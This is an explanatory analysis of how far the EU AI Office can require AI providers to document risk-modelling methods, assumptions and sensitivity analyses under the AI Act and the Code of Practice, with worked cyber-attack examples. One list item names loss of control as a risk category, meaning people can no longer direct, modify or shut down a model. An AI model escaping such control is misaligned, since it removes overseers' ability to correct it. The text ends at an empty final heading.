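# What the EU AI Office can require of AI providers' risk modelling

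## The duty to model systemic risk and who enforces it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which roughly means harm on a very large scale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. Many of them have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) sets out in far more detail than the Act how a company can carry out the assessment.

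Part of that work is risk modelling, which means tracing the steps by which an AI model could lead to a harm. Signatories of the Code commit to using "at least state-of-the-art" methods for it, but the Code doesn't name any. A provider might, for example, send the AI Office ten pages of prose describing how criminals might use its new model in a cyber-attack, why its safeguards would probably stop them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office might also want to know what method the provider followed, what it assumed about the attackers, or whether the conclusion would hold if those assumptions were wrong. Whether the Office can require this information depends partly on who the provider is, because the Act binds all providers and the Code matters mainly for those that signed it.

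### Which models and which risks

A model can become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The model may have "high impact capabilities", as shown by appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. A model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this by demonstrating from the model's actual capabilities that it presents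 no systemic risk.

It is unclear how many companies the threshold will cover. In a statement attached to the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The threshold in the July 2026 text is still 10^25. Risk-modelling requirements that are modest for a laboratory with a large safety team could be heavy for a small company that has just crossed the threshold. Small and medium-sized signatories are already allowed to shorten their reports to the Office to fit their capacity.

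In the European Commission's plain-language definition, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. It is separate from the Act's category of "high-risk" AI systems, which covers things like software for hiring or policing. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

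Every signatory must assess four systemic risks, whatever else it finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables an attack or an accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier to design or acquire
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure
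- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look beyond these four for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four, but the Code requires signatories to search for such threats, not to treat them as given.

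The four risks also differ greatly in how they can be studied. Cyber-attacks happen every day and leave records that an analyst can count, while loss of control on the scale that worries regulators has hardly any history. One modelling method is unlikely to be the best available for both, which is probably the simplest reason to doubt that the Office could impose a single method for all four.

### From Framework to Model Report

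For a signatory, the work runs in this order:

1. The provider writes a Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.
2. For each systemic risk, it develops risk scenarios, which describe how the model could lead to a particular large-scale harm.
3. It builds on the scenarios to produce a risk model, a structured account of the steps from the AI model to the harm, with or without numbers.
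4. It makes a risk estimate, a statement of how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it is.
6. It sets out the results and its reasons in a Model Report for the AI Office.

The ten pages of prose are most likely to be disputed at the third step. A provider that describes a plausible attack has written a scenario, but it is debatable whether it has also produced a risk model, because the description may leave out the stages that determine whether the attack succeeds. The fourth step does not force the provider to supply those stages, because signatories may express the estimate entirely in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

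The decision to accept a risk depends less on the risk estimate than one might expect. Signatories must define "tiers" for each of the four risks in terms of what the model can do, but they can choose whether to use risk estimates in the tiers as well. A company could therefore argue mostly from test results that the model fails at certain tasks, so it falls below the dangerous tier and the risk is acceptable. It would still have to take the risk model into account, but a poor risk model might not noticeably weaken the argument.

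A signatory must have its Framework approved internally no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before release. The Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but it can arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory has sent it an interim version with the core justification. The Office does not approve the model at any stage. The model may therefore already be on sale when an official first reads the risk modelling and finds it thin, and the company would then be asked to redo work behind a decision it has already made. The Office gets further chances to review that work, because signatories must generally update the report on their most capable models at least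 every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

### Who has signed and who has not

Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, reported about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Signatories do not necessarily have a model with systemic risk. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, and several of these companies may never need the chapter on systemic risk.

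Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025. It has therefore made the same commitments on risk modelling as OpenAI or Google, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta is not a signatory to the code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that it had declined to sign, and in October 2026 TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* still described it as refusing. Meta publishes the parameters of some of its models for anyone to download. Open release can exempt a provider from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

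The Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it signs the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance through other means. A signatory can point to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate tool for showing compliance. Meta, which refused to sign, has to persuade the Office that its own approach is good enough. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission promises only a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

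The Office cannot simply hold Meta to the commitment to use state-of-the-art risk modelling methods, because that commitment is in the Code, which Meta has not signed. But the Office may well judge the ten pages of prose against the Code anyway. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the Office's first formal requests that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, so he has seen this closely, but this is one practitioner's reading and no court has confirmed it. If he is right, a non-signatory has more freedom to choose how it models risk, but the Office may expect nearly the same quality.

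### The two dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the duties apply in full to any newer model from its release.

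In the year between the two dates, the Office received documents from providers and held technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which its staff question a company about how it assesses and mitigates risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue and, if anything, intensify. It also notes that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Before August 2026, a provider that declined to explain its assumptions faced no fine. Now, if a dialogue fails, the Office can use formal powers, from requests for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model. It sent its first formal requests before the end of that August.

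The Office's technical demands are useful only if someone can judge providers' replies. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code thought the Office needed many more people and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

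### Four things the Office could ask for

The Office could accept the provider's ten pages on cyber-attacks as they are, or it could ask for a named method, explicit assumptions, a sensitivity analysis, or some combination of these.

The AI Office currently has a narrative, a prose account of how the harm could come about and why the provider considers the risk acceptable. A narrative can be careful and well informed, but a critical reader has trouble finding where it might be wrong, because the most important judgement (how skilled the attackers are, say) may appear only briefly in a sentence about something else.

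A named method is a procedure for building the risk model, one that another analyst could look up and repeat. An example is the fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. The Office could make this demand mildly, by asking the provider which method it used and why, or strictly, by telling the provider which method to use. A legal right to ask which method a provider used does not by itself include a right to prescribe one.

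If the Office asks for explicit assumptions, the provider has to list the premises its conclusion depends on, with the reasons for each and some indication of how sure it is. In an invented example, a provider assumes that twenty criminal groups are interested in using the model against hospitals, that each has a one-in-ten chance of launching an attack in a given year, and that 5% of attacks succeed. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years on average. Someone who knows more about criminal groups can then dispute the first number without having to take apart the whole argument. Important assumptions can also be non-numerical, such as "No group could get past the safeguards without help from inside the company."

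A sensitivity analysis tests how much the conclusion changes when the provider varies those assumptions. In the same example, raising the number of groups from 20 to 25 increases the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.125 a year, which probably wouldn't change the decision to release the model. Raising the success rate from 5% to 25% increases it to 0.5, or one successful attack every two years. The decision may then depend almost entirely on a success rate that the provider guessed. Assumptions stated in words allow only a cruder test, in which the provider can drop the claim about needing inside help and check whether it would still call the risk acceptable.

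The Office could not sensibly ask for a sensitivity analysis without also asking for the assumptions, since the analysis consists of varying them. A named method is more separable from the assumptions. A provider can draw a flawless fault tree without giving reasons for any of its probabilities, or set out every assumption honestly without following any textbook procedure.

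## What the Code's text requires of a risk model and of its documentation

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber-attack. Only the evaluation duty, in Article 55(1)(a), refers to the "state of the art", which the provider's standardised protocols and tools must reflect. It also requires providers to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Risk modelling falls under Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, but sets no standard of method and does not mention documentation.

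A provider could argue that lawmakers deliberately left "state of the art" out of Article 55(1)(b), since they used it in Article 55(1)(a). The AI Office could reply that an assessment made with a badly outdated method hardly counts as an assessment, and that the two duties overlap because the testing under Article 55(1)(a) must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks. On the wording alone, the provider probably has the better argument.

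That argument matters a lot for non-signatories such as Meta, which Article 55(2) requires to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Office can tell Meta that ten pages of prose are not an adequate assessment of cyber risk, but it has to explain what is missing and why that matters, not just object that the method is old.

Signatories have committed to more than the Act's wording requires, and the Office can start from those commitments. According to the Code's opening objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Providers may also rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard made at the Commission's request) is published. Whether the Commission can fine a signatory solely for falling short of the Code is a separate question.

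### What counts as risk modelling

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has ten commitments. Most of the detail is in the numbered "Measures" under each commitment.

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop "appropriate" risk scenarios, including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the provider achieves this through best practice, the state of the art or a newer approach. A provider can therefore usually write its scenarios as its competitors do.

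Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, gives signatories less discretion. A signatory must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on its scenarios, and take into account the information it has gathered about the risk, including the results of its own tests. If those tests showed that the model could write working attack code and the ten pages, however well written, ignored this, the provider would have breached the Measure.

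The information also includes anything relevant that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has communicated to the signatory. The Office could presumably use such communications to challenge an assumption. In the earlier hospital example, the provider assumed that twenty criminal groups were interested. If the Office sends the provider evidence that there are fifty, the provider may still have reasons to prefer twenty, but it can't leave the evidence out of its risk model.

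The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk might materialise. Signatories have accepted that defined terms have their glossary meaning throughout the chapter, so they have promised to use a structured process. A company that asks its best security expert to write down whatever comes to mind has not done systemic risk modelling in the Code's sense.

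The Code is less clear about how much structure is enough. The word "structured" describes the process, not the resulting document, and the definition sets no minimum number of steps and requires no diagrams or probabilities. A provider could therefore work through the stages of an attack systematically and write up the result as prose, but it has to specify pathways. If the ten pages go straight from "criminals obtain access to the model" to "a hospital shuts down", with little about what happens in between, the Office has good grounds to say that the provider has written a scenario and not yet a risk model.

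Measure 3.4 lets providers express a risk estimate entirely in words, so the Office can't insist on numbers. The measure's examples also include a matrix of percentages and damage in euros.

However, that freedom concerns how a provider expresses the estimate. Measure 3.4 also requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", so a provider that estimates a risk as "moderate" should have used such a method to reach that estimate.

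### Doing the work and reporting it

Measure 7.3 lists what a signatory must tell the Office in its Model Report about how it identified, analysed and mitigated the risks. On risk modelling, point (1)(c) requires only "a description of the results". A signatory must use state-of-the-art methods for risk modelling, but on a narrow reading it need only report the results.

The provider in the hospital example could carefully work out the number of groups, their chance of attacking and the success rate, then report only that it expects one successful attack every ten years. The Office could not tell whether that figure came from a careful calculation or a guess.

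The opening words of Measure 7.3(1) make the narrow reading hard to defend. Signatories must describe the results of their risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". Modelling results appear in a list that follows the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum and implying further items. A reader can't understand "one attack every ten years" without the three numbers behind it, so those numbers belong in the report. Point (1)(d) also counts against the narrow reading, because signatories must justify their description of the risks, which includes the risk estimates.

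A provider has two reasonable objections. First, the same list specifies what a provider must document about model evaluations: how it ran the tests, what the tasks were, how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The drafters evidently knew how to require an account of method. Second, they knew how to require assumptions. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and must justify the estimate with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Measure 7.3 contains no such wording about risk modelling.

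Under the glossary's definition of "including", a provider can't treat the list as complete. But the provider still decides first what is relevant to understanding the results. An official has a strong case for more information if they can't follow how the provider reached its conclusion, and a weaker one if they follow the reasoning but don't believe it.

So the phrase probably closes the gap for information the provider already has. It doesn't oblige the provider to do new analysis. If the provider never checked what would happen with a success rate of 25%, it has no such result to report, and the Office would have to argue that the modelling itself was inadequate.

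The Office can use Measure 10.1 to ask about method. Signatories must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, and of their justifications for choosing a particular state-of-the-art "process or measure" if they rely on it to adhere to the Code, so that they can show this information to the Office on request. A provider would have only a weak argument that a modelling method is neither a process nor a measure. The glossary lists "methods" separately elsewhere, but it also defines risk modelling as a process.

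The Office can therefore ask a signatory which method it used and why. The signatory need not keep the answer in one place and may compile it when the request arrives, so the Office may receive reasons written months after the decision. Nothing in Measure 10.1 allows the Office to replace the signatory's choice of method with its own.

Signatories must draw up a shorter list of documents in advance: descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. Risk modelling is not on this list. According to a note in the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, Measure 10.1 covers the documentation that Annex XI of the Act requires specifically from providers of models with systemic risk.

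### Assumptions about attackers

The Measures on Model Reports explicitly mention assumptions only in Measure 7.3(1)(b), under which signatories must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about "how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems". The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", so the requirement covers use by criminals as well as by ordinary customers.

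In the hospital example, the number of interested groups and the chance that each will attack are assumptions about how people would use the model. The 5% success rate is harder to classify, because it depends on the hospitals' defences as well as on the attackers. A strict reading of point (1)(b) would let a provider leave it out, even though the release decision may depend on it.

The safety margin is another route to the same information. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a margin that accounts for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the mitigations. An appendix lists the balance between offence and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, as a potential source of systemic risk. The margin should therefore allow for the possibility that there are more than twenty groups,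 or that hospitals are easier to attack than the provider thinks.

Under Measure 7.2(1), the signatory's Model Report must give details of the margin as part of a "detailed justification" for accepting the risk. It is hard to see how a provider could explain an allowance for uncertainty about attackers without stating what it had assumed about them. It could legitimately reply that it had instead dealt with the uncertainty by setting its capability tier cautiously low. The Office could still ask how the provider decided that the tier was low enough, and the answer would probably reveal the assumptions.

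### When the justification would fail

Measure 7.2(2) requires a signatory to state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This is the chapter's nearest equivalent to a sensitivity analysis, a term the chapter does not use.

Suppose the provider in the hospital example would accept up to 0.3 successful attacks a year and expects 20 × 0.1 = 2 attempts a year. Its justification then fails if more than 0.3 ÷ 2 = 15% of attempts succeed. A provider that writes down this limit has done a simple sensitivity analysis, because it had to vary the success rate to find the limit.

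But a provider could meet the requirement with much less. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if one of the listed conditions "has materialised", which suggests that the drafters had future events in mind. The provider might list "someone publishes a new technique for getting past our safeguards" and never consider that the true success rate was 25% from the start. A sensitivity analysis would also cover that mistake. Reading the conditions as future events seems more natural, and Measure 7.2(2) then gives the Office a few warning signs but no systematic test of the assumptions.

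The Code's safety margin lets the Office require somewhat more. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the "systemic risk assessment", which the glossary defines to include risk modelling. The Code's examples are under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that has never varied its assumptions would struggle to justify the size of its margin.

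A signatory only has to "take into account" these uncertainties, so the Office would still have to press it on them. The signatory could double its estimate, call the difference a safety margin and do nothing more. The Office could ask why doubling was enough, but no sentence in the Code obliges the signatory to run a sensitivity analysis, so the Office would have to argue that any state-of-the-art modelling method includes one.

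If a signatory's full Model Report is late, the interim version it sends must contain the information under Measure 7.2 but need not contain the modelling results. The Office may therefore receive the justification, the margin and the conditions for failure before the results they are based on.

### An appendix for evaluations only

Measure 3.2, on model evaluations, contains the same "at least state-of-the-art" standard as Measure 3.3. But for evaluations Samwald and colleagues added an appendix with detailed requirements:

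- The results must be accurate within the test setting, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible.
- The evaluation team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, which a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would indicate.
- The team must have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find any.

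The Code's glossary suggests rerunning evaluations under different conditions and varying individual parts of them as one way to show that the results are sound. This is close to a sensitivity analysis, but it applies to tests of the AI model rather than to the risk model.

Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, has no such appendix. A signatory could assign the risk modelling to one junior employee for a week, with no outside review, and no specific sentence in the Code would forbid it. The rules on updating a Model Report contain a similar distinction. They list a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods as one example of a reason to update, but do not mention better risk modelling methods. A signatory must still update the report if it has other reasons to think its assessment is materially inaccurate.

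A provider can reasonably conclude that the drafters left the design of a risk model to its judgement, though the Office can reasonably answer that they chose a standard whose content comes from outside the Code because the methods were still developing. On either reading, the Office has more to prove when it criticises a risk model than when it criticises test results. An official can cite the appendix if test results are not reproducible, but to make the same criticism of a risk model, the official must first show that a state-of-the-art method would have made the model reproducible.

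### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published four months before the final Code, was more explicit about reporting. It would have required signatories to explain how they estimated each risk and to justify every decision in that process, in particular the choice between words and numbers. They would also have had to explain the limitations and uncertainties of their risk assessment, state their estimates in quantitative terms "where possible and appropriate", and use best efforts to express their safety margins in numbers where possible.

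The final text contains none of these sentences. It also omits a commitment, which Oliver and colleagues had included in the draft, to give the Office clarifications on request through further documents or interviews. The draft provided for independent outside assessments of systemic risk in general, but the final Code requires outside evaluation only of the model. Under the draft's wording, an outside expert might have reviewed the ten pages on cyber-attacks.

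The final Code made risk modelling compulsory and set the state of the art as its minimum standard. In the third draft, risk modelling was only one suggested way of developing scenarios, and a note by the drafters described such methods as useful but "not mandatory". The draft had also required every scenario to include the pathways to harm and the sources of the risk. The final Code moved the pathways into its glossary definition of risk modelling and dropped the requirement to give the sources in each scenario.

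The drafters wrote the sentence about uncertainties that the Office would now like to have, then removed it. A provider can argue that the Office should therefore not read it back into a general phrase about "relevant information". Under the third draft's principles, "Measures should be specific" and providers should clearly understand how to meet them. A duty that a company can find only by combining two Measures with a glossary entry doesn't fit that principle well.

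The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the drafters may have cut the sentence as redundant. They were trying to simplify the text, and they reduced the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10 between the third draft and the final version. The third draft came with notes explaining the main changes, but the final chapter has none, so a reader can't tell from it whether the drafters deleted a duty because it was too burdensome or because other text already covered it.

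An earlier cut to the Code's text suggests that shorter wording did not always mean a lower standard. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, described the removal of "key performance indicators" as a major change from the second draft to the third. Oliver and colleagues explained that they had removed several of these indicators because they were vulnerable to "specification gaming", in which a company satisfies an indicator but misses its purpose. The drafting history therefore shows that the Office lost some sentences that would have been useful to it, but doesn't settle what the remaining ones mean.

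### How the recitals affect the reading

The chapter begins with recitals, statements of principle that help to interpret the commitments but do not create new ones. Several favour a demanding reading of the commitments. In recital (i), for example, Signatories recognise that all Measures must be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Reading Measure 7.3 to permit a Model Report that leaves the Office unable to judge the risk modelling fits that aim badly.

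In the same recital, signatories also recognise that the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, which may matter more. The Office could therefore publish guidance that treats the main assumptions as "relevant to understanding" a modelling result, and signatories would find it hard to ignore. But guidance could hardly contradict clear wording, such as the permission to express estimates in words.

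Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, is of limited use to the Office for risk modelling because it adds nothing specific about how to model a risk once signatories have identified it. It stresses precaution where scientific data are missing or poor, as they certainly are for loss of control. But the only practical consequence it draws is that signatories should consider current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks.

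Recital (c) makes the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the risk. A provider whose model is just over the computing threshold could cite this recital to defend a short report. For the most capable models, the same recital helps the Office, since greater risk justifies closer scrutiny. Recital (a) allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider might rely on this if simple tests show that its model can't write working attack code at all, but an argument that safeguards will probably stop an attacker doesn't conclusively rule out the risk.

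Recital (f) is the main obstacle to prescribing a method. In it, signatories recognise that demonstrating equal or better safety outcomes by a more efficient alternative should count as advancing the state of the art. This may be difficult to demonstrate for a modelling method, because large-scale harms are too rare to show which method predicts them best. Still, if the Office accepted only fault trees, for example, it would exclude the alternatives that the recital protects.

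Recital (h) calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. The Code lets these companies shorten their Model Reports, but Measure 3.3 contains no similar allowance. A small signatory may therefore write less about its risk model, but it still has to build one with state-of-the-art methods.

### The words for and against each demand

The table lists the main wording that the Office and a signatory could each rely on. It has two rows on named methods, because the text gives the Office much stronger support for asking about a method than for prescribing one.

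| What the Office might do | Words for | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a narrative alone | Measure 3.4: estimates may be purely qualitative. Measure 7.3(1)(c): only "a description of the results" of the modelling | Glossary: risk modelling is "a structured process" that aims to specify pathways. Measure 7.2(1): "detailed justification" |
| Ask which method the provider used and why | Measure 10.1: justifications for choosing a state-of-the-art process, on request. Measure 3.3: "at least state-of-the-art" methods | Measure 10.1: "process or measure", with no mention of methods. Measure 7.3(1)(c): results only |
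| Prescribe a method | Recital (i): interpretation in accordance with AI Office guidance | Measure 3.3: no method named. Recital (f): recognition for equally good alternatives |
| Require explicit assumptions | Measure 7.3(1): "any information relevant to understanding" the results. Measure 7.3(1)(b): assumptions about use, including use by "other actors" | Measure 7.3(1)(b): nothing beyond use and integration. Measure 1.1: "underlying assumptions" required only for timelines. Third draft: broader duty to explain uncertainties, later removed |
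| Require a sensitivity analysis | Measure 7.2(2): conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 4.1: a safety margin that takes uncertainty into account | No mention of the term. Measure 7.6: conditions that "materialise", which suggests future events. Glossary: varying the parts of a test suggested only for model evaluations |

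## Named methods, stated assumptions and sensitivity analysis in practice

The Code asks for a structured process, and providers can choose among several. These methods differ in how much of the reasoning they record, so the choice of method largely determines what an official can check later. The experts at the workshop that led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) did not agree on which structure suits which AI risk.

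### Written scenarios

The simplest method is to choose an attacker, a target and a means of attack, then describe what happens step by step. Ransomware, for example, is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays. A good ransomware scenario covers how skilled the criminals are, how they get into the network, where the AI model helps them and what the victim loses.

Risk modelling requires discipline mostly in choosing the scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined types of attacker, target and attack. They then removed combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. A provider that records which scenarios it rejected and why can show that record to an official, who would otherwise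 see only the scenarios in the final text.

A written scenario records the order of events but usually leaves out how likely each step is and how many times a year someone attempts the full sequence.

### Fault trees and event trees

To draw a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from the harm and joins the causes at each level with AND (all are necessary) or OR (any one is enough).

Suppose a hospital shuts down only if attackers get into its network and its backups also fail. Attackers can get in with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 28%. If backups fail half the time, the chance of a shutdown is 0.28 × 0.5 = 14%.

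An event tree works in the other direction, starting from an event such as a break-in and branching at each defence, depending on whether it holds or fails. If staff miss 40 of 100 break-ins and backups fail in half of those, 20 break-ins end in a shutdown. The first large-scale use of both techniques was in a study of reactor accidents that American nuclear regulators published in 1975.

A reviewer can check either tree for a missing branch, such as an equipment supplier with its own access to the network, or dispute a single number. A fault tree is useful even without numbers. In the hospital example, both routes to a shutdown require the backups to fail, so the tree shows that the backups are the most important defence.

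Both techniques assume that the analyst can list in advance how things might go wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works for engineered systems with well-understood parts but is a poor fit for language models in open-ended use. Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees, the cybersecurity version of this method, partly because a tree drawn for one company's network may not represent other networks, and partly because experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

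### Bayesian networks

The hospital calculation treated the steps as independent. With AI, that assumption is often wrong, because a model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the next.

A Bayesian network represents dependence between factors with arrows, and each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is very good at hacking. If it is, each of two steps in an attack succeeds 80% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 20% of the time. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time on average, so an analyst who assumes the steps are independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for the whole attack. The network gives (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 34%.

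The network also shows how new evidence should change the estimate. If the first step succeeds, the model is probably good at hacking, so the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 50% to 68%. A provider could use this to connect its test results to its risk model, which providers are expected to do under the Code anyway.

A provider that uses this method can hand over the diagram and the tables. The missing arrows deserve as much attention as the drawn ones, because each missing arrow is a claim that one factor does not directly affect another.

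However, the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others needs 2^10 = 1,024 probabilities, too many for anyone to estimate sensibly. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as defenders responding to attackers, who then change tactics. Jackson and some of the same colleagues have nonetheless proposed a Bayesian network for judging whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set risk threshold, with defences included as factors.

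### Expert estimates and Monte Carlo simulation

Another approach is to break the risk into a few quantities and ask experts to estimate each one. In a Delphi study, the experts first answer separately, then discuss their reasons, then answer again. Each gives a best guess and a range.

The analyst turns every range into a probability distribution, a curve showing which values are more likely. A computer then draws one value from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

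This method can leave the fullest record of the four: every expert's estimates, ranges and reasons, the curves fitted to them, and the code. But if a provider runs an excellent simulation and reports only the average, the official learns hardly more than they would from a sentence of prose.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyber-attacks

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of this last type in December 2025. Their subjects range from amateur phishing to state espionage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

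Each model multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps that must all succeed, taking the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

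The team first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using historical data and a review by a cybersecurity expert. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

This was a lot of work. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight risk models, the team prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

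With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine risk models. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the AI estimators' output was that AI tools might hinder already skilled attackers, but part of the drop is probably an artefact. The AI estimators' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

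The results are less useful to the AI Office than the record of how the team reached them. For instance, to estimate how many groups carry out ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the team started from reports that LockBit, once the leading ransomware operation, had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assumed that the three biggest operations had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They then assumed that a third of these, which they put at 200, were groups of about ten people. After narrowing this further, they chose 10 as the most likely number, with a range from 1 to 40.

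A reader can dispute almost every line of this calculation, but only because the team wrote down its working. For example, the smaller operations might have 20 affiliates each, and a third of 700 is actually 233.

The paper also states assumptions that aren't visible in any single number: attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, defenders don't improve their defences in response, and each step of an attack either succeeds completely or fails. The assumption about access would matter a great deal to a provider whose ten pages of prose rely on safeguards. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could get around them, but they suggest adding the probability of getting access as a further factor. A provider that did so would have to state how often it thinks its safeguards fail.

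The team also ran a sensitivity analysis to measure how much each of the four quantities contributed to the uncertainty in total damage. All four contributed similar amounts, so better data on only one would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

### A record for every path to harm

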